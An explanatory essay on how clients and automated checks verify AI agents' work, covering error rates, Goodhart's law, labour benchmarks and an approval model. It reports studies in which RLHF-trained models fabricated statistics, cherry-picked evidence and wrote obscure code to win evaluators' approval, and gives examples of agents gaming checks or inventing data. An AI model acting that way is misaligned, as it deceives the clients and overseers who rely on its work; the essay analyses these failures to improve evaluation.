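# Verifying the Work of AI Agents: Client Judgement, Objective Checks and How Each Can Be Gamed

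## What does it mean to verify an AI agent's work?

Verifying an AI agent's work means finding out, before anyone relies on it, whether the work is fit for its intended use. The practice is old. Builders call it inspection, software firms call it acceptance testing, and an editor who reads a freelancer's article before paying for it does much the same. The main difficulty, also an old one, is that people often buy expert work because they cannot do it themselves, so they cannot easily tell good work from bad.

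*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent by a loop. A large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) plans a step toward the goal, the software around it carries out the step, for instance by running a command or editing a file, and the model uses the outcome to plan again. A chatbot that answers a single question has no such loop. Reid and colleagues also explain why agents do best at programming. A program can check code and errors surface quickly, which gives developers a clear signal for training. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it, and a long-range plan has no known right answer to check it against. How easy a kind of work is to check therefore affects how good agents become at it, as well as how far anyone can trust the result.

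The *client* is the person, firm or AI system that commissions the work and will use it. The *brief* is the client's description of the work, usually in ordinary language and usually incomplete. The agent hands in a *deliverable*, and an *evaluator* accepts or rejects it. The evaluator may be the client, an outside expert, a program or another AI system.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for paying agents over the Ethereum blockchain, keeps these roles apart. The client funds the job, the agent submits the work, and from then on only the evaluator can mark the job completed. Completion releases the money to the agent's side, while rejection or a missed deadline returns it to the client, so the agent goes unpaid if the evaluator never looks at the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes the opposite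 default. The work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period, so a client who never looks at the work still pays.

For example, the owner of a small wholesale business might pay an agent 600 dollars for a workbook that forecasts next year's sales and a two-page report that explains the forecast. The file must open, its totals must match the company's ledger, and the forecasting method, when the evaluator runs it on past months, must come within 5 percent of actual sales. A script can check all of that in seconds. The owner also wants sensible assumptions and a clear report, which a person has to judge by reading the work.

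An evaluator can check the deliverable, such as a workbook or report, or the way the agent produced it. Tomašev and colleagues call these outcome-level and process-level monitoring. Process-level monitoring means going through the agent's log to see, for example, which files it read and what it did when the totals didn't match. The log can reveal problems that don't show up in the workbook, such as a sales figure that the agent made up because a download failed. But monitoring the process takes more resources, and Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential chiefly for jobs that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state, and that people reading long reasoning traces become unreliable at spotting errors.

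### Two meanings of "subjective" and "objective"

*Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (2025), a survey of agent systems, makes the usual division between subjective evaluation, which reflects human criteria and suits qualities such as helpfulness, and objective evaluation, which uses quantitative metrics. The division is useful, but it mixes two questions. The first is whether the criterion for success depends on somebody's preference or on a fact. The second is whether the verdict comes from a person or from a fixed procedure. The answers can combine in four ways, and the forecast job contains an example of each.

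The owner has to read the report to decide whether its tone is right for the bank, which is a matter of preference. The owner also prefers short reports, but a page counter can check that. Whether the forecast treats a one-off order from last March as regular demand is a question of fact, but it probably takes an accountant who knows the business to notice. A script can check other facts, such as whether the totals match the ledger.

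*Client judgement* means accepting or rejecting a deliverable based on someone's opinion of it. An *objective check* is a procedure, fixed in advance, that gives the same verdict whoever runs it. Both terms describe only where the verdict comes from, so an objective check can enforce a matter of taste and a client can be wrong about a matter of fact. Many objective checks also depend partly on human judgement. A script may measure a forecast's error on past months, but a person chose the months and decided that 5 percent was good enough.

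### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

*False acceptance* means passing defective work, and *false rejection* means refusing sound work. Suppose that a firm orders 100 forecasts like this one, and that hindsight shows 80 of them to have been sound and 20 defective. The evaluator's verdicts might have fallen out like this:

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 72 | 8 (false rejections) | 80 |
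| Defective work | 5 (false acceptances) | 15 | 20 |

The false rejection rate is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent, and the false acceptance rate is 5 out of 20, or 25 percent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, defines the two rates in the same way but calls them the false negative rate (the share of correct answers rejected) and the false positive rate (the share of incorrect answers accepted).

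An evaluator's error rate should not be calculated as a share of accepted work, because that share also depends on the agent. Of the 77 forecasts that the firm accepted, 5 are defective, or about 6 percent, and a manager might well quote that as the evaluator's error rate. If the agent gets worse and 40 of the next 100 forecasts are defective, the same evaluator, with the same two rates, will accept 10 defective forecasts and 54 sound ones, so almost 16 percent of the accepted work will be defective.

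Gupta and Joshi also measure the quality of a check with a single figure, one minus both error rates, which here is 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65. An evaluator who accepts everything scores zero, and so does one who tosses a coin. The figure is useful for comparing checks, but it weighs the two error rates equally, which clients can rarely do. Here, refusing a sound forecast leads to a quarrel over 600 dollars, while accepting a bad one may fill a warehouse with stock that nobody will buy.

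Programs can falsely reject correct work, just as human reviewers can. A checker that compares answers character by character can reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports a similar fault in τ-Bench Airline, a test of airline customer service. On two of its tasks, type errors (mismatches between kinds of data, such as a number and a piece of text) led the grading program to mark an agent's correct actions as wrong.

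### What makes work easy or hard to verify

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task that affect how to delegate it. Verifiability and subjectivity matter most for acceptance. *Verifiability* depends on how difficult it is to validate the outcome and how many resources that takes. A mathematical proof rates high because a program can check it line by line, while open-ended research rates low. *Subjectivity* is the extent to which success depends on preference instead of fact. The paper's example of a highly subjective task is designing a compelling logo.

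Whether work is subjective is a separate question from whether it is hard to verify. The sales forecast is factual, but the owner has to accept or refuse the workbook now, a year before next year's sales will show how good it was. The logo is purely a matter of preference, yet an owner who knows what he wants can judge it at a glance. Tomašev and colleagues therefore make different recommendations for the two properties. Where verifiability is low, they call for agents that the client already trusts, or for expensive oversight by people. For highly subjective work, they want a person to specify what counts as good and to give feedback over several rounds.

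They then describe four ways to reach a verdict. In *direct inspection*, the client examines the deliverable. The client needs the skill, tools and authority to do this, and the deliverable must not be too complex to examine. The owner can check the ledger totals this way. Tomašev and colleagues limit direct inspection to work with high verifiability and low subjectivity. That seems right when both parties have to accept the verdict, but a client who orders a logo for his own shop can decide whether he likes it without anyone else's agreement.

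In a *third-party audit*, someone better placed to judge the work checks it, such as a certified expert, a panel or a specialised auditing agent. The owner might pay an accountant to check the assumptions, though on a 600-dollar job the accountant's fee could use up much of the money the agent saved.

*Cryptographic proof* lets an agent show that it ran a particular program correctly on given data and got a given result, without revealing the data. If the forecast drew on confidential figures from retailers, the agent could prove to the owner that the agreed test on past months gave an error of 4 percent without disclosing those figures. The proof gives mathematical certainty that the program ran correctly, but it doesn't establish whether the test used a sensible selection of months.

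In *consensus*, several verifiers answer the same question, and those who give the majority answer earn a reward. This method is reliable only to the extent that the verifiers are independent of one another.

The framework is a proposal for future markets in which agents hire agents. It leans toward work that a machine can check, and Tomašev and colleagues advise splitting a task until every part can be verified by an available method. They concede that verification can still fail. People disagree about subjective work even when they have precise written criteria, and some errors appear only long after the client has accepted the work.

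### Why a measure loses value once someone optimises it

The error rates in the table assume that the evaluator's check has no influence on the work, but in practice it has a great deal. Developers train agents on scores, and clients choose agents that score well and pay when they accept the work. This creates *evaluation pressure*, which favours whatever does well with the evaluator. The usual consequence is described by Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes its best-known wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

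El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between M and G. Anyone who picks the deliverables with the highest M picks partly for high G and partly for high ξ. How much harm this does depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the link between measure and goal weakens among the top-scoring deliverables, but extremely slowly. If large discrepancies are common enough, the link can vanish, so that a higher score no longer means better work. It can also turn negative, so that chasing the score makes the work worse. In such cases, even a measure that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal can mislead someone who keeps only the top 14 percent.

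*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that makes this concrete. A system produces three kinds of output. Kind A appears 49 percent of the time, with a true acceptability of 0.9 and a score of 0.62. Kind B also appears 49 percent of the time and is worse on both counts, at 0.6 and 0.48. Kind C is rare, at 2 percent, and has the lowest acceptability, 0.4, but a spurious feature lifts its score to 0.64, the highest of the three. Over ordinary output the score is a fair guide, since C hardly ever turns up. Now let an agent write several drafts and hand in the one that scores best. The example's numbers imply these averages:

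| Drafts written | Score of the draft handed in | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection helps because it weeds out B, but too much finds C. The score rises all the way down the table, so a client who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) follows Manheim and Garrabrant in naming four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional kind, the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top scorer is partly lucky. In the extremal kind, strong optimisation produces unusual cases where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated, as with output C. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal kind with length. Informative answers tend to be long, so an evaluator may come to reward length, and padding then raises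 the score without adding information. In the adversarial kind, the agent manipulates the measure itself. For example, an agent could meet the 5 percent limit perfectly by copying last year's sales into the column that should hold the method's predictions for those months.

Evaluation pressure is strongest during training, where two methods are relevant. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which output people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program replaces the reward model and either compares the final answer with a known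 one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes responses like those that passed more likely.

Both methods optimise a stand-in for quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that RLHF reduces many-sided human preferences to one number, and that automatic checks reward a right answer whether the model reasoned its way there or guessed. Experiments also show the rise and fall seen in the table of drafts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how the 2022 scaling-laws study optimised a model more and more strongly against a learned reward model and tracked quality separately. Quality rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. However, the study measured quality with another model, which stood in for human judgement.

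A gap between score and quality can arise even when an agent does not mean to deceive. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews research on these gaps and concludes that they are a property of the measure, whatever the optimiser intends, and that they widen with optimisation pressure. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small workshop study, reports a case from legal reasoning. After training, the model's answers on 84 held-out examples scored higher on surface features but were less accurate. Training also inflated the diagnostic score that was supposed to reveal the problem.

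## How does a client judge finished work, and how reliable is that judgement?

A client may refuse finished work because they found a defect or simply because they don't like it. Many contracts contain a *satisfaction clause*, which makes payment depend on the client being satisfied, so courts have long had to decide whether dislike is a good enough reason not to pay.

### Personal satisfaction and the reasonable client

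In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), Gibson offered to make an enlarged portrait from a small photograph of Cranage's dead daughter. They agreed that Cranage need not take or pay for the portrait unless it satisfied him perfectly. He was not satisfied and refused it. The Supreme Court of Michigan ruled that he owed nothing. The court conceded that the portrait may have been excellent, but said that under the agreement only Cranage had the right to decide.

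*Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983) concerned aluminium siding on a factory extension that Baystone was building for General Motors in Indiana. Baystone hired Morin to put up the walls, and the contract left the decision on acceptability to General Motors. General Motors' representative rejected the siding because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from an acute angle. Baystone had another firm replace it and refused to pay Morin the balance of its price. A jury found for Morin, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. Judge Richard Posner pointed out that people don't usually expect a factory to be beautiful, and that the contract specified unpainted aluminium, which is seldom uniform. He doubted that the parties had meant to let Morin's payment depend on one person's taste, so the jury could ask whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied.

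Section 228 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US contract law, turns this distinction into a rule of interpretation. If it is practicable to determine whether a reasonable person in the client's position would be satisfied, courts should prefer to read the clause as requiring only that. This usually isn't practicable with a portrait, so the test is whether the client himself is honestly satisfied. Cranage could refuse a picture he disliked, but he couldn't reject one he liked on the grounds that he had decided he couldn't afford it. The rule is only a preference, and a clearly worded contract can make the client's own satisfaction the test for any kind of work.

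The standard also determines whether a verdict can be wrong. If the wholesale business owner only has to say whether he likes a logo, his honest answer can't be wrong, so it makes little sense to ask about his error rate. But if he has to say whether a reasonable client would accept the sales forecast, he can be wrong, and someone else can check his answer.

### The reasonable client in practice: the Remote Labor Index

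The largest published use of the reasonable-client standard on agents' work is the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, most of them past jobs that freelancers on the Upwork platform agreed to sell. They include architecture, video, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars, while the averages were 28.9 hours and 633 dollars. Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's own deliverable. An agent gets the brief and the files, and evaluators then compare its work with the professional's on a three-point scale:

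1. The agent's work satisfies the brief less well than the professional's, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent earns a 2 or a 3. Each verdict came from a majority of three independent evaluations, each with a written justification. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, against a suggested limit of 20. Evaluators had instructions to stop early and fail the work if they found a flaw that made it unusable, and to forgive small omissions that the professional had also made, since the professional's work represents what the original client accepted.

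Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, with a separate list of criteria for each project. They dropped these because a deliverable could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design and other work that is hard to specify. Instead, they had evaluators judge each deliverable as a whole, as reviewers do with scientific papers and grant applications. This also saved time, because an evaluator could go straight to the worst problem without working through a long list.

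At the launch in October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects out of 240. Most of the failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7 percent, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6 percent and inconsistencies between files in 14.8 percent (some had more than one fault). One agent handed in an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

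Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, less than a year after the launch. Part of the gain may come from a more generous set-up, in which agents now have up to 24 hours per project, a larger budget and a second agent that criticises each draft as a demanding client would. By October 2026 the best models produced passable work on about a fifth of the projects, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In the newest comparisons, which Anthropic published on 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

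The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives no margin of error for these rates. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the margin on a score of 41.3 percent would be about 6 points either way. They aren't quite a random sample, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client and work whose quality takes time to show. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and similar benchmarks are well defined and self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI can do a whole job. Well-defined tasks also make the evaluators' work easier, since they seldom have to guess what the client wanted.

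### Blind comparison by experts

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable is the agent's, and they are trained on the mistakes AI systems commonly make. This probably helps them find faults, but it may also lead them to examine the agent's work more closely than the professional's. Blind comparison is one way to avoid this.

For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them as an open set. For that set, experts from the same occupation saw the request and compared unlabelled deliverables from a professional and from AI models, judging which was better or whether they were equally good. Each comparison took over an hour on average, about five times as long as a verdict in the Remote Labor Index.

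GDPval's headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with the professional's. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4. It gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). The company now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, but that gain does not show a client how often the work is as good as a professional's.

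In October 2025, the best agents matched professionals almost half the time on GDPval but only 2.5 percent of the time on the benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the work being tested. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, while their own benchmark uses whole commissions that often need video, audio or 3D models.

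Evaluators in the two benchmarks also answer different questions. An expert can prefer one of two reports without thinking either is good enough to use. The owner of the wholesale business has one forecast and nothing to compare it with, so he needs to know whether it is good enough to use. Blinding also has limits, since an expert who has read a lot of AI prose may recognise it without a label.

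### How far evaluators agree

If acceptance depended mostly on who was judging, evaluators would often disagree. Pairs of human experts agreed 71 percent of the time in GDPval, and evaluators in the Remote Labor Index agreed on acceptance 94.4 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the work of two agents and say which was closer to acceptable, or whether they were equally close. Two evaluators gave the same answer in only 56.9 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for random answers. They chose different agents in just 5.9 percent of cases. In the remaining 37 percent or so, one evaluator chose an agent and the other called it a tie.

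The 94.4 percent agreement rate is weak evidence of reliable judgement, because two evaluators who reject nearly everything will usually agree by chance. If each accepted 3 percent of deliverables at random, without opening a file, they would both reject 94.09 percent (0.97 × 0.97) and both accept 0.09 percent (0.03 × 0.03), so they would agree on about 94.2 percent.

Real evaluators open the files, but we can still learn little from the headline figure about the few deliverables that might be good. The following table illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which two evaluators judge 1,000 deliverables, agree on 944 of them and both accept 20, which is close to the automation rates at launch.

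| | Second evaluator accepts | Second evaluator refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator accepts | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| First evaluator refuses | 28 | 924 | 952 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

In this example, the second evaluator accepts only 20 of the 48 deliverables that the first accepts, or 42 percent. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement after correcting for what chance alone would produce. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it is about 0.39. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how many deliverables both evaluators actually accepted.

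Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often on acceptance as agents submit more complex work, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. At an automation rate of 41 percent, evaluators who accepted that share of work at random would agree only about half the time, so another 94.4 percent agreement rate would be strong evidence that the method works. The Center for AI Safety reports its higher scores without a new agreement figure.

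Evaluators can also agree and be wrong. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had rated at least as good as the professional's, to catch false acceptances. Two of them also re-judged 50 randomly chosen comparisons to look for false rejections. They found no mistakes and concluded with 95 percent confidence that the false rejection rate is at most 5.8 percent.

That figure is a percentage of all comparisons, most of which involved bad work, whereas the false rejection rate is a percentage of sound work only. If evaluators had wrongly rejected work in 5.8 percent of all comparisons, they would have rejected more than twice as much sound work as they accepted (2.5 percent). Nothing in the study suggests that they did, but 50 comparisons are too few to rule it out.

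A majority vote reduces some kinds of error. The evaluator from section 1 accepts 25 percent of defective work and rejects 10 percent of sound work. If three such evaluators make their mistakes independently, the majority will accept 15.6 percent of defective work and reject 2.8 percent of sound work.

Evaluators often make the same mistakes for the same reasons. One project in the Remote Labor Index asks for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. An evaluator has to inspect the 3D model to notice this, so three evaluators who look only at the picture will all accept the work.

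A majority vote can miss a defect more often than a single evaluator would. If a defect is so well hidden that each evaluator misses it 60 percent of the time, a majority of three will miss it about 65 percent of the time. If any one member can block acceptance instead, the panel will miss the defect only about 22 percent of the time. But if each member wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound work, the panel will reject about 27 percent of that work. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad deliverable would do to the client.

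### Work whose quality the buyer never learns

So far we have assumed that the evaluator can recognise good work, but buyers of some goods can't judge their quality even after delivery, or can do so only at considerable expense. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these *credence goods*. A shopper can see the colour of a coat before buying it, and a diner knows after the meal whether it was good. But a patient who has his appendix removed feels much the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased.

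Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, sort the resulting abuses into too little work, unnecessary work and charges for work the seller never did. In their model, sellers have reason to be honest if, among other conditions, buyers can see which service they received or can hold the seller liable when the service fails to solve the problem. Someone must therefore be able to establish either what work was done or whether it solved the problem.

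A sales forecast is partly a credence good. If next year's sales come in 8 percent above the forecast, the method may have been bad, or it may have been good and the year unusual, and the owner can't tell which from a single year. He also has no forecast from a more careful agent to compare with his own.

The client can still learn a good deal in ten minutes with the workbook and the report. He can tell whether the file opens, whether the report is two pages long and whether he understands it. He may also spot that the report and the workbook give different annual totals. Because he knows his trade, he will notice if the December peak is missing or if the forecast includes a customer who left in the spring. An outside expert might well miss the lost customer.

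He will probably miss other defects. The agent may have tested its method on the same months it built it from, which makes almost any method look accurate. It may have typed numbers into cells that should contain formulas, so the forecast won't change when he corrects an input. If the method treats last March's one-off order as regular demand, next March's figure may still look plausible to him.

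The owner's ten minutes is close to the 11.4 minutes that evaluators spent in the Remote Labor Index. But those evaluators were trained and could compare the work with a professional's finished version of the same job, whereas the owner has only the brief he wrote. The reliability figures from such studies are therefore weak evidence of how well an ordinary client judges work on his own. The owner can best judge the presentation, which is also what an agent can most easily improve without improving the forecast.

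### What judgement catches that a list of criteria misses

Someone who writes a list of criteria has to think of the defects in advance. For the owner's report, the list might require two pages, a stated method, a set of assumptions and a chart. The agent can supply all of these and still open with three paragraphs of warnings that would make a loan officer think the business was in trouble. The owner will see the problem at once, though he would not have thought to warn against it in the brief.

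Another Remote Labor Index project asks for a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a differently cut stone. The Center for AI Safety judges Fable 5's ring far better than earlier attempts by AI systems, but on closer examination finds it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone have a crude, rounded shape. A rubric could cover the prongs only if its author had thought of them. Agents also make some mistakes that no professional would make, such as a house that changes its appearance from one view to the next, so experience with human freelancers is a poor guide to what a rubric should cover.

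A client can also judge how much a defect matters. The total score on a rubric often doesn't measure how useful the work is. For example, a forecast workbook with made-up sales figures is worthless, even if it meets the other nine of its ten criteria.

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried AI systems on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, so the evaluator is a client who would use the result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average on Epoch's rubric. A client who receives work of that standard still has to find out what is missing. In a follow-up with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

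Lists do help when client and agent disagree, because "It isn't right" gives the agent nothing to correct and a court or arbitrator nothing to examine. Written reasons partly solve this problem without a list fixed in advance. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, built their table of common faults by sorting the justifications from roughly 400 evaluations after the verdicts had been given. A client who writes down why he refused one forecast can include the reason in the brief for the next.

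## Why does pressure to win approval favour persuasive agents over capable ones?

An agent can win more approval by doing more of its work well or by getting the client to accept more of its bad work. Which raises approval more depends on how often the agent already succeeds and how well the client can tell good work from bad.

### What approval rewards

Suppose that a share *c* of an agent's deliverables is sound. The client accepts a share *a* of the sound ones and a share *b* of the defective ones, so *b* is the false acceptance rate. The agent's approval rate, meaning the share of all its deliverables that the client accepts, is then:

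approval = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

In this simple model, an agent becomes more capable when *c* rises and more persuasive when *b* rises. Persuasion here covers anything that makes defective work look sound, including argument, polish and concealment. An extra point of capability turns a point of defective work into sound work. The client accepts sound work at the rate *a* instead of *b*, so approval rises by *a* − *b* points. An extra point of persuasion affects only the defective work, so it raises approval by 1 − *c* points.

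Suppose half of the agent's work is sound, and the client accepts 80 percent of sound work and 45 percent of defective work. These figures are invented for illustration. The table shows what the client accepts out of 100 deliverables if the agent then gains ten points in either capability or persuasiveness.

| | Sound work accepted | Defective work accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 40 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
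| More capable agent (*c* = 0.6) | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| More persuasive agent (*b* = 0.55) | 40 | 27.5 | 67.5 |

A ten-point gain in capability raises an agent's approval rate by 3.5 points, while the same gain in persuasion raises it by 5. Anyone who trains, selects or pays agents by approval rate will therefore favour the more persuasive agent, even though the more capable one delivers ten more sound pieces of work and gets fewer defective ones approved.

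The return to capability, *a* − *b*, equals one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is how Gupta and Joshi measure the quality of a check. So a client who judges badly also rewards capability weakly. As the agent becomes more persuasive, *b* rises and the reward shrinks further. If *b* rises to 0.65, ten points of capability add only 1.5 points of approval. If *b* reaches 0.8, the client accepts sound and defective work equally often, and extra capability adds no approval.

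Capability reduces the effect of persuasion on approval in the same way, because a more capable agent has less defective work to pass off. At *c* = 0.9, with the original acceptance rates, ten points of capability still add 3.5 points of approval, but ten points of persuasion add only 1. The two gains are equal when 65 percent of the work is sound. Persuasion therefore raises approval most on the work that an agent usually gets wrong.

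That still includes a lot of commissioned work. The best agent scores 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, so on projects of that kind, greater capability wins more approval than greater persuasiveness only if *a* − *b* is above about 0.59. The evaluator in section 1, at 0.65, would be just above that threshold. The owner of the wholesale business, who has ten minutes and no professional's version for comparison, might not reach it.

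The model ignores how much training each kind of improvement takes. If an agent can learn to write a confident summary with far less training than it needs to forecast sales, pressure to win approval may favour persuasion even when *c* is high. The model also assumes that persuasion affects only bad work, whereas a clear explanation can help a client recognise good work, which raises *a*. An agent that raised both acceptance rates by ten points would gain ten points of approval at any level of capability. Only the rise in *b* harms the client, so the harm from training agents to win approval depends on which rate rises.

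### Training for human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing human evaluators' verdicts on models' output before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). It is an early result, and the models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which was small even then.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues ran RLHF twice on this task, using a different reward model each time. One was trained to imitate people's ratings of such arguments, and the other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models.

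The other task was to write programs for problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for this task. In a pilot study, people usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63).

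The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, whom Wen and colleagues hired through Upwork, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
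|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs. In the run with the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as a case study. The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

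With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5 percent of answers, worse than a coin toss ("not sure" counted as a refusal). If about half of the model's answers were right, people must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones. In the approval model, *a* − *b* would then be negative, so a more capable model would have won less approval.

Wen and colleagues also found that, before RLHF, the question-answering model often invented evidence unrelated to its answer, or began by defending one option and finished by defending the other. After RLHF, it invented relevant statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and kept its argument consistent. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of figures the model had made up.

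The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small, separately named pieces of code) and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up following the code and relied on their own tests. One program passed four tests an evaluator had written, which left him certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the tests in the collection. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

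Wen and colleagues tested whether software could catch what people missed, using a detector that examines a model's internal activity. The detector had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models.

They then repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less. The flawed reward, rather than RLHF itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the harm. However, approval of these more capable models rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, their explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators marked themselves unsure.

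The programming run is weaker evidence about human approval than the two question-answering runs, because its reward came from tests rather than people's ratings. It still shows that an agent can learn to get faulty work past people without seeing their judgements, if its training relies on the same shortcuts they do.

### Would more careful evaluators have caught the errors?

A QuALITY passage runs to about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Most people would need a quarter of an hour to read it, but evaluators had only three minutes for these questions. They used all three, and they averaged about nine of their ten minutes on the programs. Wen and colleagues may therefore have measured how well a model can fool people who are short of time.

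Time limits could have made the effect larger, since the answer key for QuALITY comes from readers who had no time limit, and people who take long enough can generally find the right answers. But the limits were the same before and after RLHF, so hurry alone can't explain why the verdicts got worse. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the run, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

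Careful ratings during training didn't prevent the problem either. The task-specific reward was based on ratings from people who had no time limit, and false acceptance still rose by 24 points in that run. Even people who take their time can be swayed by a well-constructed argument, and a reward model can learn that bias from their ratings.

Whether the objection matters in practice depends on how long clients spend checking. A verdict took 11.4 minutes on average in the Remote Labor Index and more than an hour in GDPval. Many clients use agents to save time, and checking everything thoroughly might take them longer than doing the job themselves. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits or compare more and less skilled evaluators, so their study doesn't show how much extra time would be enough.

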